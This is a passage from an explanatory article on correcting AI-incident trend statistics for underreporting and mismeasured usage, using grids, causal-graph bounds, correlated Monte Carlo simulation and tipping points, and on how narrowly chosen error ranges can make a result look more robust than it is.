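Correcting for a fourfold fall in reporting gives a ratio of 0.78, and correcting for a twofold overstatement of growth in use gives 0.39, so harm per use still falls under either correction alone. Correcting for both gives a ratio of 1.57, a rise of 57%.

A grid lets readers choose the row and column they find most plausible, but it doesn't show how plausible any cell is. Adding a row for a larger fall in reporting would change the fraction of cells in which harm per use fell, so that fraction, eight in nine here, isn't the probability that it fell. Grids also grow quickly, since six uncertain quantities with five values each produce 15,625 cells.

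The order of the corrections doesn't matter here because they only multiply and divide, but it would matter if one of them subtracted. Suppose a database has 150 entries, 30 of which are false, and records 10% of real events. The true number of events is (150 − 30)/0.1 = 1,200. Dividing first and subtracting afterwards gives 1,470. Brown and colleagues advise undoing biases in the reverse of the order they arose, so the false entries should be removed first. The review *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* lists seven software tools that handle both mismeasurement and unmeasured confounding. Three make the corrections in sequence, and four make them simultaneously.

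### Bounds computed from a causal graph

With more variables, it may not be obvious which combination of errors distorts the result most, so Fawkes and colleagues use a computer to search for it. They study fairness measures, which compare how a classifier treats different groups of people, and assume an auditor knows only each person's group, the true or recorded outcome, and the classifier's prediction.

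The auditor first draws a graph that includes the suspected bias. For example, a criminal-justice dataset may record new convictions instead of new offences. The auditor then sets a limit on the bias, called the sensitivity parameter, such as the largest share of people whose recorded outcome may be wrong. A solver finds the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure among all causal models that fit the graph, the data and that limit. Repeating the search with larger limits shows how much bias it takes before the measure stops being informative.

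The search is feasible because every variable has only a few possible values. If automation and harm are each present or absent, a deployment can respond to automation in only four ways: harm either way, no harm either way, harm only with automation, or harm only without it. A causal model is then a list of how common each response is, and the solver searches through such lists. If the solver stops early, its bounds are still valid but may be wider than necessary.

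Fawkes and colleagues applied this to 14 standard datasets and found that small biases could make many fairness measures meaningless. Their clearest example of combined errors uses equalised odds, the larger of the gaps between groups in false positive rates and false negative rates. They had trained a classifier to keep these gaps small, but with up to 5% of outcomes wrong and up to 5% of people missing from the data, the upper bound on this measure reached its largest possible value.

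How biases combine depends on the measure. For the gap in false positive rates alone or false negative rates alone, the range from both biases together was roughly the sum of the two separate ranges. For measures of how often the classifier's predictions are right in each group, the combined range was smaller than the sum. Adding up separate sensitivity analyses would therefore be about right for the first kind of measure and too pessimistic for the second. Demographic parity was the most robust because it compares only how often each group receives a positive prediction and doesn't use the outcome.

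Nobody seems to have applied this method to AI incidents, and several parts would have to change.

| Part of the method | Fairness audit | Incident data |
|---|---|---|
| One case | A person the classifier assessed | One use of an AI system |
| Quantity to bound | A gap between groups | Harm per use in 2025, divided by harm per use in 2023 |
| Missing cases | Up to 5% of people in the main example | Nearly all uses, and probably most harm events |
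| Useful sensitivity parameter | The share of people missing | The change in the reporting probability between the years |

As with simpler worst-case bounds, assuming a limit on how much reporting changed narrows the result far more than assuming a limit on the share of missing cases. The solver accepts any such limit that the analyst can write with sums and products of probabilities. The analyst also has to supply the amount of use and its range of error.

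Fawkes and colleagues note that the method can't readily express interference, in which one case affects another. Interference occurs in incident data whenever a famous case leads journalists to look for similar ones.

An analyst doesn't need the solver for a simple ratio. Suppose reporting in 2025 was between one-sixth and 1.5 times its 2023 level, and measured use grew between half and twice as much as actual use. The bounds on AIUC's ratio are then 0.196 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.07 and 0.196 × 2 × 6 = 2.35. Each bound requires both errors to be at their extremes at the same time.

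### Simulation from stated distributions

Simulation takes into account that such extremes rarely occur together. *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error*, a paper on abortion-related deaths, divides the method into three steps. Researchers decide which biases are likely, describe the probable size of each with a distribution, and draw from those distributions thousands of times to estimate what the results would have been without the biases.

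Mengesha and colleagues do something similar for AI incidents. For each estimate, the analyst chooses an uncertainty factor u. If the estimate is 100 and u is 2, the true value has a 95% chance of being between 50 and 200. The logarithm of the true value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation ln(u)/1.96. The computer draws values for harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) in both years, then calculates how each changed.

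Each draw falls into one of five classes. If exposure rose, the trend is "mitigating" when harm per exposure fell and "escalating" when it rose. If exposure fell, the corresponding classes are "receding" and "concentrating". A draw is "unclassifiable" if either quantity changed by less than about 5%.

Their case of chatbots and self-harm shows how unstable a database count can be. A language model found 2 matching entries in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. It also estimated that the entries described 2 instances of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, at least a 5,000-fold increase.

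Nearly all of it comes from two composite reports. One is about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The other is OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which is closer to a count of opportunities for harm than of harmful responses. Of the other ten entries for 2025, six describe individual people, three describe safety tests, and one is a warning from a psychologists' association. If we count only individual people, the increase is threefold.

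Mengesha and colleagues use the database only as a lower limit on harm. Even 110,025 is less than 3% of the 4 million harmful conversations they estimate for 2025, so the limit hardly affects the simulation. They chose uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The first row below gives their result, and the other two are recalculations from the same estimates.

| Method | Mitigating | Escalating | Unclassifiable |
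|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 58.6% | 9.8% | 31.6% |
| Without the adjustment for uncertain direction | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| With harm and exposure sharing their common errors | 80% | 5% | 15% |

The simulation puts the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation at about 82%. The published figure of 58.6% is not that probability, because a further adjustment lowers it by moving weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about a trend's direction.

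The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate. If the true number of conversations about self-harm in 2025 were twice the estimate, the estimate of harmful ones would double too, and harm per conversation would stay the same. Independent draws treat this shared error as two separate errors, which exaggerates the uncertainty about harm per conversation. The last row of the table corrects for this while keeping the overall uncertainty factor for harm at 2.

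The simulation doesn't test the assumption that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. If they had 40% of the conversations in 2025 and didn't improve at all, about 44% of all conversations would have been harmful, instead of a third. This is still below the 60% estimated for 2024, so the conclusion that the harmful share fell would still hold.

### A joint correction of the incident-to-usage ratio

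The same kind of simulation can correct AIUC's ratio of 0.196. For illustration, suppose the best guesses are that reporting halved between 2023 and 2025, with an uncertainty factor of 3, and that measured use grew as fast as actual use, with an uncertainty factor of 2. These are the ranges that gave bounds of 0.07 and 2.35.

The standard deviations on the log scale are ln(3)/1.96 = 0.561 for reporting and ln(2)/1.96 = 0.354 for use. The simulation then has four steps:

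1. Draw two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard bell curve.
2. Calculate the correction for reporting, 2 × exp(0.561 × z₁), and the correction for use, exp(0.354 × z₂).
3. Multiply 0.196 by both corrections.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.

For example, if z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0.5, the corrections are 3.50 and 1.19, and the corrected ratio is 0.82. Over many draws, the median ratio is 0.39, and 95% of the ratios are between 0.11 and 1.44. A ratio above 1 means that harm per use rose, and this happens in 8% of draws.

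Here too, the two errors may not be independent. As AI becomes a routine part of search engines and office software, the press may ignore more of its failures, and user counts may include more people who barely use it. Both errors make AI look safer than it is, so a large correction for one would tend to accompany a large correction for the other. To give the corrections a correlation of 0.8 on the log scale, the analyst replaces z₂ in step 2 with 0.8 × z₁ + 0.6 × z₂. The draw that gave 0.82 now gives 1.01.

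The correlation between errors can also be negative. Heavy publicity could lead people to open accounts they hardly use and journalists to report more incidents, and these two errors would partly cancel.

| Correlation between the corrections | 95% range | Chance that harm per use rose |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.20 to 0.78 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0.11 to 1.44 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.07 to 2.16 | 14% |

The simulation can also help the analyst decide which data to collect. Knowing exactly how fast use had grown would lower the 8% only to 5%. Narrowing the uncertainty factor for reporting from 3 to 1.5 would lower it to 1%, so a validation study of reporting would be more useful.

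None of these percentages account for uncertainty about how AIUC averaged its series. The chance that harm per use rose is 31% with geometric means and 91% with arithmetic means, so the choice of average matters more than either of the errors in the simulation.

### How a chosen range can manufacture robustness

An analyst who wants a reassuring answer can get one by choosing narrow ranges for the errors. Suppose a report on AIUC's ratio of 0.196 considers falls in reporting of up to fourfold and overstatements of growth in use of up to 25%. It could truthfully state that harm per use fell in every scenario, because the worst one gives 0.196 × 4 × 1.25 = 0.98, which is still below 1. Slightly wider ranges would have changed the conclusion, but few readers would notice because both limits sound generous.

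Distributions allow the same trick. All the rows below start from a ratio of 0.196 and assume independent errors.

| Best guess for reporting | Uncertainty factor for reporting | Uncertainty factor for use | Chance that harm per use rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1.5 | 1.5 | Less than 0.1% |
| Unchanged | 3 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Halved | 3 | 2 | 8% |
| Halved | 5 | 3 | 17% |
| Fell to a third | 3 | 2 | 21% |

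An alarmist could just as easily choose the last row, because the incident data don't favour one row over another. Mengesha and colleagues say they have no formal method for setting uncertainty factors. In their chatbot case, factors of 1.3 for harm and 1.2 for exposure would have raised the weight of "mitigating" from 59% to 98%.

Leaving an arrow out of the graph can have an even stronger effect. Fawkes and colleagues reanalysed data on reoffending in which the record missed some offences but contained no false ones. When they removed the arrow from people's other characteristics to the recorded outcome, the bounds on the false negative rate shrank to a single number, however many offences the record missed. They warn that unrealistic assumptions of this kind give a false sense of security, and recommend first running an analysis with as few assumptions as possible. Readers can then see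 which later assumption narrows the result.

### What a report should contain

A sensitivity analysis is useful only to readers who can check the choices behind it. Brown and colleagues ask researchers to state their assumptions and justify each parameter value. For a claim based on AI incidents, this requires reporting at least six items.

| Item | Entry for the corrected incident-to-usage ratio |
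|---|---|
| Estimand | Harm events per unit of AI use in 2025, divided by the same figure for 2023 |
| Graph | Harm events and reporting affect recorded incidents; actual use affects measured use; the spread of AI into everyday software affects both reporting and measured use |
| Source of each range | None, since the ranges are illustrative; a real report could cite yearly validation samples for reporting and providers' logs for use |
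| Tipping points | A 5.1-fold error in either reporting or use, or any two errors that multiply to 5.1 |
| Joint result | 0.39, with a 95% range of 0.11 to 1.44 and an 8% chance of exceeding 1 (14% with a correlation of 0.8) |
| Fixed in advance | Nothing, because AIUC had published its ratio before anyone chose the ranges |

Tipping points are the best protection against an error range chosen to favor the result, because they don't depend on that range. A reader who sees a tipping point of 5.1 next to an assumed error of "up to fourfold" will know how close the result was. The analyst should also give tipping points for other values that matter. For an insurer whose premiums assume that harm per use at least halved, the relevant error is 2.6-fold rather than 5.1-fold.

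Each range needs a source that the reader can look up or a clear statement that it is a guess. If experts supplied the range, analysts should report who they were and whether they had already seen the result. The reported range should also include random error, which matters much more for a handful of incidents than for hundreds.

The last item requires a dated public record of the choices, which here are the data series, the type of average, the ranges and the correlation. The software from Fawkes and colleagues stores the graph and its constraints in a short text file, which an analyst could publish before collecting any data. Analysts who later find a good reason to change something can report both versions. It is too late to do this for the comparison of 2023 with 2025, but analysts could still publish such a file before the annual figures for 2026 appear.
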